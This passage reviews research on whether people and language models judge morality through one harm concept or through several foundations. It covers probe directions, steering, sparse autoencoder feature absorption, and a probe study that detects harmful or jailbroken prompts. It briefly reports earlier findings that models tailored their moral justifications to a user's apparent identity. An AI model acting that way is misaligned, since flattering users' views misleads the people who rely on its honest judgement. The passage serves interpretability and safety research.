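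Chen and colleagues (2025) found something similar without asking for any judgements. Participants watched a feature film in the scanner, and the researchers compared their brain activity with earlier annotations of the film's moral content. Four dimensions (virtue, vice, hierarchy and rebellion) had markedly different patterns of activity but shared some areas, particularly the temporoparietal junction, which is involved in thinking about other minds.

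The classifier may have relied on the subject matter of the scenarios, as a probe on a language model might. Scenarios about sanctity often involve bodies, for example, and scenarios about authority often involve parents or bosses. Brain activity could therefore differ between the two even if people judged both by the same principle.

### How each side answers the other

Haidt, Graham and Ditto, on the blog of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, accuse the monists of switching between a strong claim, that all morality reduces to perceived harm, and a weak one, that harm is the most important concern. They accept the weak claim, at least for Western cultures, and argue that the experiments support only that one. They also object that the monists test a caricature of moral foundations theory, with five sealed-off mental modules, when the theory requires only that people be prepared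 to learn some moral concerns more easily than others. One set of studies that found little political difference in moral judgement had samples of only 79 to 111 people and counted moderates as conservatives.

Pluralists also worry that monists stretch the word "harm" too far. If impurity is harm to the soul and disrespect is harm to authority, a monist can describe almost any wrong as harmful, and the differences between the foundations remain, as differences between kinds of harm.

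Schein and Gray call this pluralism of harms a strength because it explains why people disagree. They compare the foundations to musical genres, which are useful for sorting songs but don't explain how people hear music. More recent work has tried to predict who will see which harms. *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* (Womick, Kubin and colleagues) reports twelve studies in which people's assumptions about who is vulnerable usually explained the link between ideology and moral judgement better than the foundations did. A review, *Morality in our Mind and Across Cultures and Politics* (Gray and Pratt, 2025), still treats perceived harm as the common theme behind moral differences.

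A study can avoid the stretching problem by defining harm narrowly. *Which appraisals are foundational to moral judgment?* (Piazza, Sousa and colleagues, 2019) reports four studies that separated harm, meaning pain and suffering, from injustice. In a summary, Piazza reports that injustice mattered most but was not the only factor. This counts against the view that moral judgement rests on suffering alone, but not against the view that it rests on harm alone, if injustice is a kind of harm. The result doesn't favour moral foundations theory either, because some of the five foundations added little or nothing to the prediction of people's judgements.

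Other psychologists doubt that the foundations or the harm template are basic. Strupp-Levitsky, Noorbaloochi and colleagues (2020), in *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, trace the foundations to motives such as empathy and the need for certainty. *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* treats moral judgement as ordinary categorisation that shifts with context, and objects that dyadic morality relies on necessary and sufficient conditions. The objection seems a bit unfair to Schein and Gray, who describe their template as fuzzy and a matter of degree. But if categorisation does shift with context, even a good direction for "wrong" might fail in some contexts.

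There is fairly strong evidence that harm matters in more moral judgements than pluralists once thought, but much weaker evidence that nothing else matters. No list of moral foundations has held up well enough for an engineer to use it as a guide.

### Judging and being right

Monism and pluralism also name views in ethics about what is valuable, rather than how people judge. A utilitarian who believes that only welfare matters can accept that people judge by six foundations, and conclude that some of these lead to wrong judgements. A philosopher who believes that justice and welfare are separate goods can accept that people notice injustice only when they perceive harm. Ethics Unwrapped's *Why Are We All Outraged?* points out that Gray's work is about how people make moral decisions, not what they should decide. Even a complete theory of moral judgement would therefore not settle which values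 engineers should give a language model.

### From people to language models

The argument that a language model should pick up the structure of human morality relies on people passing on their norms through language. Yu and colleagues add that people use language to set, enforce and revise those norms.

Schein and Gray objected to this kind of inference in 2018, when writing about text analysis rather than language models. They argued that the language of values on Twitter or in Congress can't reveal how people make moral judgements, any more than reviews in *Rolling Stone* can reveal how the mind processes music. A single process of moral judgement can produce many different words. For example, someone who condemns only what seems harmful will still need "traitor", "cheat" and "bully" to say who did what to whom, and a model of her writing will have to distinguish these words.

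Text could also give misleading support to monism. If Haidt is right that people often cite harm to defend verdicts they reached on other grounds, their writing will overstate the role of harm in their judgements. Nineteenth-century opponents of masturbation, for example, compared its effects to those of plague and war. A model trained on such arguments might link sexual purity to harm more closely than the writers' own intuitions did.

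A model might also have learned only moral vocabulary. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models changed their moral justifications to suit the user's apparent identity, or endorsed abstract principles but didn't follow them when judging concrete cases. They argue that their steering results show more than this "moral mimicry". Steering does change the model's answers, but a direction that represents only the vocabulary of loyalty could also change answers to a questionnaire written in that vocabulary. Cases without moral words would be a better test. A researcher could give the model the sentence about gishing, swap the man and the girl, and see whether the harm direction responds to who did what to whom.

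An engineer cares less about whether a model judges as people do than about how the model is organised. She can still use psychology's rival hypotheses and the scenarios it has tried on people. The research also shows why she needs to control for severity. Earlier researchers found that intention matters less when people judge incest than when they judge murder, and concluded that people judge the two by different processes. Schein and Gray point out that people also consider murder worse. Similarly, if the examples of cruelty used to find a model's directions are more serious than the examples of disloyalty, the two directions will differ in severity as well as in kind.

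### Predictions that would tell the theories apart

The angles between directions are a poor test, because both sides can predict the same ones. Suppose a model represents a betrayal as (2, 1, 0) and a desecration as (2, 0, 1), where the first entry is perceived harm and the other two are specific to loyalty and sanctity. The cosine between them is 0.8. On dyadic morality, the model's verdict on how wrong an act is should depend only on the first entry. On a simple pluralist theory, the verdict might be the sum of all three. For the desecration, the two theories then predict:

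| Change to the activation | Wrongness if only harm counts | Wrongness if all three count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 3 |
| Remove perceived harm | 0 | 1 |
| Add 1 to sanctity | 2 | 4 |

The separate directions that Yu and colleagues found are therefore compatible with either theory. To distinguish between the theories, a researcher would have to change one entry and measure both the model's verdict and its rating of how harmful the act is. The harm rating is needed because a monist could say that a stronger sense of sanctity raises the model's estimate of harm to the soul. If the verdict on the desecration became more severe while the harm rating stayed the same, that would be evidence for pluralism in the model. If the verdict changed only when the harm rating did, across all the foundations, monism would be the better description.

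Moral foundations theory also predicts that care and fairness lie close together, but they did not in most of the models Yu and colleagues studied. Morality as cooperation predicts separate directions for family and group loyalty, and a shared component that includes bravery and respect for property. Breaking a taboo should barely register on that component if it has no effect on cooperation. Dyadic morality predicts that such a violation will register more strongly the more harmful the model represents it to be.

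Even if a model judged everything by a single principle, such as perceived harm, an engineer might not find a single direction for harm to edit. Perceived harm in Schein and Gray's sense combines an agent, a victim and a causal link between them, and a model could represent these separately and put them together differently for each sentence.

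## How far moral concepts share one axis inside models

Researchers can test the unified and fragmented views by measuring the cosines between a model's directions for different moral concepts. The cosines between the directions for cruelty, cheating and disloyalty should be near 1 if the model represents them as one thing, and near 0 if it represents them as unrelated. The evidence so far is mixed. Shah and colleagues found 55 harm directions that nearly coincide, while Yu and colleagues found that moral foundations are mostly separate. Neither team checked how similar the directions for unrelated concepts are under the same method. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, an August 2026 study by Orion Reblitz-Richardson, made that comparison.

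### Collapse, isolation and integration

The study distinguishes three patterns. In collapse, all the moral directions converge on one, so the model can detect that a text involves morality but can't distinguish between kinds of moral concern. The unified view predicts this pattern. In isolation, the directions are at right angles to one another, as a strict fragmented view would predict. In integration, the directions are distinct but share a component, which fits the nested view.

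The study labels a result "collapse" only when the mean cosine is above 0.95, and "isolation" only when it is near 0. "Integration" could therefore cover almost any value in between, so the cosine itself matters more than the label.

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes for six foundations (the usual five plus liberty) on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model from the research institute Ai2. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, 32 for training and 8 for testing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the pairs from handwritten examples, and automatic checks filtered them. A typical pair contrasts a moral sentence, "She betrayed the woman", with a neutral one, "She greeted the woman". The two sentences have the same length, structure and topic, so the probe can distinguish them by little except the moral content and whatever else differs with the changed word.

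At layer 7, the mean cosine between pairs of the six directions was 0.26. Individual pairs ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority. The mean stayed between 0.23 and 0.27 in the ten layers where the directions were fairly stable when the training pairs were resampled. Two larger models from the same family gave similar results, with means between 0.19 and 0.29 across their layers.

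To interpret the mean cosine of 0.26, suppose that each direction has length one and is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to one foundation, with all these parts at right angles to one another. The cosine between any two directions is then the squared length of the shared part, so about 26 percent of each direction's squared length would be shared and 74 percent would be specific to its foundation. The first component of the six directions accounted for 38 percent, but this is the same finding in another form, since the formula for equal cosines gives that figure when the mean cosine is 0.26.

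The study also reports that the six directions have an effective dimension of 5 at every layer. This is the maximum possible, because the calculation first subtracts the average direction, and six points can span at most five dimensions around their average. Six random directions also score 5, so the result is not strong evidence for separate foundations. It rules out collapse into fewer dimensions, but it doesn't show whether the foundations are integrated or isolated.

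### Comparing morality with grammar and tense

A positive cosine between moral directions might come from the method rather than the model. To test this, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way, for sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. These used the same number of training pairs, and each sentence again had its own neutral counterpart. All six probes reached 100 percent accuracy at their best layer, but the mean cosine between their directions was 0.013, about one-twentieth of the mean for the moral directions.

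This control shows that the method doesn't produce the moral result by itself. But the six control concepts, which include tense and topic, don't belong to a common category the way care and fairness do, so there was no reason to expect their directions to be similar. A fairer comparison would use six kinds of one non-moral thing, such as six sports or six illnesses. If their directions also had a mean cosine of about 0.26, the moral result would be an ordinary case of narrow concepts sharing a parent concept. That would still support the nested view, but it would give no reason to think that models represent morality as especially unified.

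### How the shared component develops

Ai2 has released copies of OLMo-2 1B from every thousand steps of its early training. Before training, the mean cosine was 0.06 and the probes did no better than chance. After 1,000 steps, the cosine was 0.18 and the probes were 73 percent accurate. The cosine peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 steps, when accuracy was 97 percent, and then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. So the model seems to form the shared component early and then gradually separate the foundations, at least over this stretch of training.

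Vocabulary may explain much of the early rise. In a companion paper, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a probe trained on pairs like "betrayed" and "greeted" began to work at step 1,000. Another probe had to distinguish sentences such as lying to one's parents "to protect" a brother and lying "to humiliate" him. The verb is the same in both, so the moral difference depends on context, and this probe began to work only around step 5,000. The six foundation probes used the simpler pairs, so part of what their directions share might be a signal for morally loaded words.

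### No sign of the predicted groups

Moral foundations theory puts care and fairness in one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity in another. Liberty is counted here in the first group. If models followed the theory, the cosine similarity between the directions for these concepts would be higher within each group than between the groups. Reblitz-Richardson found no layer where the directions formed these two clusters.

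The formal test could not have reached significance at the usual 0.05 level, however. There are only ten ways to divide six foundations into two groups of three, so even a perfect result would have a p-value of 0.10. The actual p-values were between 0.40 and 0.80, and the theory's division never ranked above fourth of the ten. This is weak evidence against the theory's grouping, though Yu and colleagues also failed to find that grouping in most of their models.

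The study instead emphasises a pairing of care and sanctity, which were in the same cluster at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both are about protecting something vulnerable. But at all three layers for which the study reports all the cosines, care and sanctity were less similar than the average pair. They may cluster together mainly because both are far from the other foundations. Loyalty and authority are a more convincing pair, with a cosine of 0.42 at the last layer, and they were also close in Yu and colleagues' models. Authority and liberty were almost as close, at 0.39. Since people usually appeal to liberty when they object to authority, these directions may partly reflect the common subject of who has power over whom.

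The study originally defined integration as a shared component plus relationships that match moral psychology. Its results show the shared component but not those relationships.

### How the contrast changes the answer

The study's most useful result may be from a deliberately flawed control. Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of 40 neutral sentences, instead of pairing each sentence with its own matched counterpart. The mean cosine was 0.53, twice the figure for the moral foundations.

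Subtracting the same neutral average from two unrelated concepts can make them look related. Suppose the concepts have average activations of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the neutral sentences average (0, 0, 1). Subtracting the neutral average gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), whose cosine is 0.5 only because the same vector was subtracted from both.

Contrasting the concepts with one another instead removes a real shared component, as it did with poisoning and unfair dismissal. If a researcher contrasts each foundation with the average of the others, the resulting directions add up to zero. If the k directions have equal length, the mean cosine between pairs is then −1/(k − 1) in any model.

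| Concepts | Contrasted with | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated concepts | Their own neutral twins | 0.013 |
| Six moral foundations | Their own neutral twins | 0.26 |
| Six unrelated concepts | One shared neutral set | 0.53 |
| Any six concepts | The other five | −0.20, by arithmetic |

Some of Yu and colleagues' directions contrast the foundations with one another, so they can't show how much the foundations share. The others contrast every foundation with the same breaches of social convention. Using the same breaches each time may add a common component, as the shared neutral set did, but it may also remove one, because people disapprove of both moral wrongs and bad manners.

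The measured overlap also depends on how researchers calculate the directions. At the first layer of OLMo-2 1B, the six moral directions had a mean cosine of 0.22 when calculated with probes and 0.41 when calculated from differences in means. A probe gives less weight to whatever doesn't help it separate its own two groups, so it keeps less of the component the directions share.

### Is the single axis of harm real?

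Shah and colleagues used the same ten harmless prompts for all 55 probes, which may have made their dominant direction look stronger than it is, as the shared neutral set did. This is an inference from the OLMo controls, and nobody seems to have tested it on Shah and colleagues' data.

The shared set of harmless prompts probably can't explain the whole result under ordinary conditions. With 55 directions, a mean cosine of 0.53 would put about 54 percent of the energy on the first component, and Shah and colleagues found at least 95 percent in nearly every layer. But the effect grows when the harmless prompts are very different from the harmful ones. In the example above, moving the neutral average from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 3) raises the cosine between the unrelated concepts from 0.5 to 0.9. The cosine reaches 0.95 when the neutral average is about 4.4 times as far from the origin as the concepts.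 The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they could differ in style, length and subject as well as in harm.

An experiment on the same Llama model would help settle how much the harms share one axis. A researcher would pair every harmful prompt with a similar harmless one, such as a question about building a pipe bomb with one about building a pipe organ, and retrain the 55 probes on these pairs. If the harms share as much as the moral foundations do in OLMo, the first component should hold only about 27 percent of the energy. If it still held around 95 percent, the unified view would have much better support.

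The second experiment would train probes for 55 harmless topics, such as gardening and chess, against Shah and colleagues' original ten prompts. If these topics also produced one dominant direction, the direction could not be specific to harm.

### Directions from other texts

A direction for care should be roughly the same whichever sentences a researcher uses to find it. Reblitz-Richardson checked this in OLMo-2 7B with 30 vignettes that psychologists had written and tested, five for each foundation. Contrasting the vignettes with a shared neutral baseline gave directions with a mean cosine of 0.42 to 0.62, depending on the layer. Reblitz-Richardson treats this as a replication because the cosine is again positive, and attributes its size to the small number of vignettes. The shared baseline could also have raised the cosine.

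The directions depended more on which dataset they came from than on which foundation they represented. The care direction from the vignettes had a cosine of only 0.19 with the care direction from the original sentences. For the other foundations, this cosine ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. Within the original dataset, the directions for different foundations had a mean cosine of 0.41 when calculated in the same way.

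This also raises doubts about the shared component. If it were the same in both datasets, it alone should produce cosines of around 0.4 between them, unless the specific parts happened to point in opposite directions. The actual cosines were about half that or less. Much of what the six directions share within a dataset may therefore come from sentence style or the baseline rather than a general concept of morality.

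### What a dilemma adds

The study then looked at dilemmas, in which two foundations conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony, which sets care against authority. There were 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, and each had a neutral twin. Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for every pair and measured how much of its direction lies in the plane of the two foundations involved:

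S = ‖projection of w onto the plane of a and b‖²

Here w is the unit-length dilemma direction, and a and b are the two foundation directions. S would be 1 if w were a mixture of only a and b.

S averaged about 0.12 at the best layer for each pair, compared with 0.04 for foundations not involved in the dilemma and 0.001 for random directions. The model seems to represent which foundations are in conflict, but those foundations account for only about 12 percent of the direction. Using all six foundations hardly raised that share. The study concludes that most of the rest represents the conflict itself, and that the model represents "moral tension itself, not a pre-resolved judgment".

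That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. The dilemmas are short stories, while the foundation sentences are plain statements, and the study finds that this difference in style explains why the two kinds of direction form separate clusters. In the comparison with the vignettes, which involves no dilemmas, the care directions from the two datasets have a cosine of 0.19, so one accounts for less than 4 percent of the other. By that standard, 12 percent is quite high. Showing that the remainder is about conflict would require similar stories that involve only one foundation.

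On the dilemmas, the foundation directions still scored the moral text above its neutral counterpart in more than 90 percent of pairs. A direction can evidently rank texts well even if most of it is specific to the sentences used to find it.

### Morality or emotional charge

"Betrayed" is a more unpleasant word than "greeted", so the six moral directions might share a component for emotional charge. The six control concepts don't rule this out, because only sentiment is emotional, and a single emotional concept can't reveal a component that several would share. The study acknowledges this gap and says the missing control is a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with neutral twins. Measuring the cosine between the existing sentiment direction and the moral ones would be a quicker check.

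Models have directions for good and bad that are not specifically moral. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) found one for positive versus negative emotion using nine category names and about 450 unlabelled sentences. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) compared 28 scales, such as excited–calm and bland–savory, and found that bad–good contributed most to their first component in every model. Kozlowski and Boutyline found the same kind of component in the middle layers.

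*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) provides the best evidence on how this relates to morality. The researchers wrote pairs of phrases in which one is better than the other by some standard. A moral pair contrasted comforting a crying child with mocking the child. A pair about prudence contrasted inspecting a tent before a camping trip with forgetting to, and one about etiquette contrasted greeting the host at a party with avoiding the host. Other pairs concerned taste or evidence. Five people who did not know the intended categories rated the pairs, and 227 pairs passed.

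In 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the direction from worse to better in moral pairs had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the corresponding direction in the pairs about other standards. Adding the non-moral direction to a model's activations also made it judge moral phrases more favourably. The attention heads that most affected moral answers also affected answers about other standards. When the prompt contained the word "morally", removing ten of these heads from each model typically reduced its preference for the better version by 23 percent in moral pairs and 28 percent in the others.

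These directions separate good from bad, while the OLMo probes separate moral from neutral sentences, so the cosines aren't directly comparable. But many of the OLMo pairs may contrast something bad with something neutral, as the betrayal example does. If so, some of the 26 percent that the OLMo directions share could be the general distinction between good and bad that models also apply to tents and party manners.

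Models distinguish moral matters from others. When Liga and colleagues asked what each phrase was "a matter of", the models agreed with human raters 81 to 92 percent of the time. They could also do this within a single topic. For example, driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt is mainly a moral matter, while leaving your own unfastened is mainly imprudent. A classifier trained on the other pairs picked out the moral version in 90 percent of such cases. Yet this information had little effect on which version the models preferred. In seven of the eight models tested, removing the direction for moral words weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by only 2 to 11 percent, though it affected nonmoral pairs less or not at all.

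### What an engineer could do with the shared component

Several moral directions may share a component that the model doesn't use. Reblitz-Richardson found that removing a foundation's direction affected text about that foundation more than text about the others, but did not compare this with removing a random direction or test the shared component separately. An engineer could test it by steering the model along the shared component and checking whether its verdicts on cruelty, cheating and disloyalty all change while its verdicts on etiquette stay the same. If the etiquette verdicts changed too, the component would be the general good–bad axis.

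That axis would make a poor target for a value edit, because pushing a model along it changes how it evaluates non-moral things, such as a badly trimmed hedge, as well as cruelty. Even if the shared component turned out to be purely moral, about three quarters of each foundation's direction in OLMo lies outside it and would not change if only the shared component were edited.

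## Gaps in broad sparse features

A model can have a shared direction for harm even if no sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on it has a latent that fires on every kind of harm. Suppose an SAE has a latent that fires on theft, fraud and assault. An engineer who read the passages that activate it most would label it "harm", but those passages would not show her that it never fires on poisoning. Feature absorption is one known cause of such gaps. It happens when the latent for a specific concept takes over part of the role of the latent for a more general one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for numbers that stops firing on dates and percentages once those have latents of their own.

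### Why one latent costs less than two

Let h and p be perpendicular unit vectors for harm and poisoning. If we ignore whatever is specific to theft, a text about theft has the activation h. A text about poisoning has the activation h + p, because poisoning is also a harm. The obvious dictionary has one latent along h and another along p. Both latents fire at strength 1 on the poisoning text, so a sparsity penalty that adds up the strengths equals 2.

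The SAE could instead give its poisoning latent the direction (h + p)/√2, which also has length one. That latent alone can rebuild the whole activation at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is exact either way, but the merged latent incurs a smaller penalty. If the penalty counts active latents instead of adding up their strengths, it falls even further, from two to one. However, the harm latent must now stay off when the text is about poisoning, or the SAE would add harm twice, so it becomes a latent for "harm, except poisoning".

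The latent that merges poisoning with harm is never wrong, because poisoning always involves harm. This fits Dorrell's result that in an optimal dictionary, no latent is active only when another is.

### The proof and the toy model

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave this fault its name and proved that the sparsity penalty rewards it. They describe a range of SAEs with a number δ, which runs from 0 for no absorption to 1 for full absorption:

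| Latent | Encoder weights | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | h − δp | h |
| Poisoning | p | p + δh |

On a text about some other harm, the harm latent has strength 1 and the poisoning latent 0, so the SAE rebuilds h. On a text about poisoning the strengths are 1 − δ and 1, and the SAE rebuilds

(1 − δ)h + (p + δh) = h + p

The reconstruction is therefore perfect for every δ. If a share q of texts involve poisoning and a share r involve only other harms, the average sum of strengths is

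q(2 − δ) + r

The loss falls steadily as δ rises. If poisoning appears in 5 percent of texts and other harms in 20 percent, the loss drops from 0.30 to 0.25. Full absorption has the lowest loss as long as poisoning appears in any of the texts.

In this proof, the poisoning latent's direction gets longer as δ rises, which is why the sparsity penalty for a poisoning text falls to 1 rather than 1.41. The conclusion is the same if every direction is held to length one. The penalty is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls from 2 with no absorption to 1.62 at δ = ½ and 1.41 at δ = 1. The proof compares only SAEs of this form, so it establishes an incentive for absorption but doesn't show that training always follows it.

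In a toy model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on artificial activations made from four features at right angles to each other. When the features appeared independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the second feature (the child) could appear only with the first (the parent), the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The latents for the other two features were still correct.

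Real harms vary in severity. The researchers tested something similar by letting the parent's strength vary slightly, and absorption became partial. With the child present, the parent's latent fired at only 0.22 when the parent's true strength was 1, and not at all when it was 0.75. A harm latent with this fault might fire faintly on a serious poisoning and miss a milder one. Absorption was also partial when the parent was absent from 5 percent of the child's appearances. Replacing the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents didn't help, because merging two latents leaves room for another within the limit.

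### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B using the first letters of words, because the test needs a concept whose presence nobody disputes. They gave the model a list of words with their first letters and had it supply the letter for the last word. They then trained a probe for each letter and compared it with the best latent in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs, using dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents.

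No SAE matched the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones. In SAEs with many active latents, they missed fewer of the right words but fired on more of the wrong ones.

One latent at layer 3 looked like a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most such words but not on "short". A second latent, which fires on "short" and "SHORT", fired on that word instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction.

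The researchers then switched off one latent at a time. Switching off the "short" latent greatly weakened the model's preference for the answer "S", and no other latent had a comparable effect. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, switching that latent off had little effect. In the SAE, the latent for the word carried the information about its first letter.

So both the model and the SAE's reconstruction contained the information. Someone who looked only at the main S latent would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent "short" as starting with S. Similarly, a harm latent that does not fire on poisoning is not evidence that the model treats poisoning as harmless or lacks a broad concept of harm. This weakens arguments for the fragmented view that rely on what SAE latents fire on.

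### Measuring absorption

A concept can also divide between latents without leaving a gap. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l, and a researcher who uses both has the whole concept. To allow for this, they first collect a letter's main latents, adding another whenever it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. They then look for words that the probe classifies correctly but on which no main latent fires. Such a word counts as absorbed if one latent affects the model's answer far more than any other, and if that latent's direction has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. For each letter,

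absorption rate = absorbed words / words with that letter that the probe identifies

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear trend across layers. The measured rates are probably too low, because the measure ignores words where several latents share the absorbed part or where the main latent still fires weakly. The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so switching off latents at the word itself has little effect.

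The benchmark SAEBench uses a version that works at any layer. As Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) explain in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, it measures how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction and does not switch latents off. If w is the probe's direction, latent i contributes the share

fᵢ(x)(dᵢ·w) / (x·w)

*AbsTopK* (2025) counts a latent as absorbing when this share is at least 0.4 and the latent's cosine similarity with the probe is at least 0.025. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), the main latent for a letter misses three words out of ten and other latents cover all three, so the score is 30 percent.

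Scores can be much worse than that. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* reports a rate of 0.49 for a standard SAE with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. A harm latent this unreliable would miss about half of the harmful cases that a probe could identify.

### Detecting harmful intent

In a 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect prompts in which a user asks Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They expected a classifier that used only a few SAE latents to work better on unfamiliar prompts than a dense probe, which is an ordinary probe that can use every entry of the activation. A dense probe can pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless requests, and they thought a few well-chosen latents would be less likely to.

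The training data combined harmful prompts from HarmBench with harmless ones from Alpaca. Some of the harmful prompts had jailbreaks added, which are pieces of text meant to get a model to comply anyway. The data also included harmless prompts made to look harmful, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contains. There were 4,046 training examples and 1,014 validation examples.

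The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, including a dataset of innocent requests that models often refuse by mistake. It also used different jailbreaks and different ways to make a harmful text harmless, such as asking for synonyms of its key words. A classifier that had only learned the training jailbreaks would fail this test.

The dense probe's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the new prompts. Shah and colleagues' probes did much worse on new prompts, but each learned from only ten harmful examples. With more and better data, a single direction can evidently detect harmful intent across a wide range of requests.

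Single latents did much worse. The post's summary says they failed even to fit the training set, but its results section says the best latent from one SAE came close to the dense probe in some cases. That SAE had extra training on conversations, which overall closed about half the gap. The post is also inconsistent about how many latents are enough. The summary says a classifier needs about 20 to fit the training set, while the results section says five or more largely close the gap to the dense probe. Both sections report that classifiers with several latents did well on familiar prompts and clearly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

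The SAE's full output was also missing some information. The team trained a dense probe on the rebuilt activations instead of the original ones. This made almost no difference on familiar prompts, but on new prompts performance fell by 0.048 with the standard SAE and 0.039 with the one that had extra training. The team calls the loss significant in the summary and slight in the results section. If 0.048 is a drop in AUROC, about one pair of prompts in 20 would be ranked in the wrong order, compared with about one in 1,000 for the original activations.

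The SAEs did help the team clean their data. One of the best latents for separating the two training sets seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers realised that only the Alpaca prompts contained questions. They corrected this and other differences in format before training the final probes, so the SAEs contributed to the dense probe's success. Shah and colleagues' dominant direction might partly reflect the same difference, since their harmless prompts also came from Alpaca.

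### Why the latents may have failed

Absorption could produce this pattern. If the main latent for harmful intent missed weapons and fraud because narrower latents had absorbed them, adding those latents to the classifier would let it detect both harms. But the classifier would still miss other harms in new prompts, because it had not selected their latents.

Smith and colleagues mention absorption as a known fault of SAEs, but they did not measure it here, and their results have other possible explanations. The model may not represent harmful intent as a simple combination of a few concepts. The probe might then combine many concepts, and no small set of latents could match it. The label may also be fuzzy and depend on the judgement of whoever wrote the datasets, although it would then be surprising that the probe worked so well on new ones. The dictionary may lack some of the necessary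 directions. Or it may have good latents for both the accidental differences and the real ones, in which case a small classifier would not necessarily use the real ones.

The researchers guess that several of these explanations are partly right. The loss in reconstruction is evidence that absorption is not the only cause. Pure absorption moves information from one latent to another but leaves the reconstruction perfect, so a probe trained on the rebuilt activations should perform as well as one trained on the originals.

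These results, along with similar failures by other groups, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority. Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected to treating this experiment as a test of how well SAEs break activations into concepts. He argued that even with a perfect decomposition, classifiers that use a few latents might not outperform dense probes on new data. He thought the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. He thought a fairer test would have people choose which latents to use or exclude, based on what the latents mean.

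A member of the DeepMind team replied that a small gap would have been acceptable, but such a large one suggests the SAEs did not find the right concepts. Marks is right that performing worse than a dense probe doesn't make a decomposition bad, since the probe learns from labels and the SAE does not. But his objection is weaker against the reconstruction result, which doesn't depend on selecting a few latents.

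One commenter raised a problem that matters more for editing values. The model's own concept, which the commenter called "schmarmful" intent, might differ slightly from the concept of harmful intent in the datasets. An SAE that captured the model's concept exactly would then score worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The commenter suggested predicting what the model does, such as whether it will refuse, instead of what people call harmful. An engineer who wants to edit the model's own concept would learn more from that test.

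### No measurement yet for harm

Researchers could adapt the first-letter test to harmful intent. They would collect harmful prompts on which the dense probe fires but the best latent doesn't, and then check which other latents contribute to the probe's direction. If a single narrow latent, such as one for poisoning, accounted for most of the contribution on each prompt, absorption would be a good explanation. If the contribution on each prompt were spread across a dozen latents for violence, secrecy, requests for instructions and so on, harmful intent would look more like a combination of concepts. No one appears to have published a measurement of absorption in latents for harm or any other ethical concept as of 2026.

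A related study from that year at least goes beyond spelling. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, studied families of nouns from WordNet, such as fruit with its children apple, banana and pear, in the small model Pythia-160m. They use "absorption" for something different, the replacement of several narrow latents by one broad one. Suppose that a text mentions k children, that each child adds a part of length α to a shared direction of length one, and that every active latent costs λ. Separate latents for the children rebuild the text exactly at a cost of λk. One latent for the parent costs only λ but leaves an error of α²k. The parent alone is therefore cheaper when

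λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for a text that combines violence and fraud, and about 0.31 for a text with five kinds of harm. A single broad latent is therefore more attractive for texts that mix many kinds of harm, and it is never the better choice for a text with only one kind.

In the SAEs for Pythia, the balance between parent and child directions varied across families roughly as the theory predicts, with rank correlations on held-out families of −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. This is fairly good evidence that hierarchies affect what SAEs learn about ordinary nouns. But the researchers adopted this measure only after their preregistered measure turned out to depend mostly on family size. At layer 6, adding a child's direction made the model favour the parent category as much as adding the parent's direction did, so the study did not isolate a latent for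 the parent alone.

### Nested dictionaries

The best-known remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* trained one with 65,536 latents in which the first 2,048 also had to rebuild each activation on their own, as did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. The loss adds up the errors at all five sizes:

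loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

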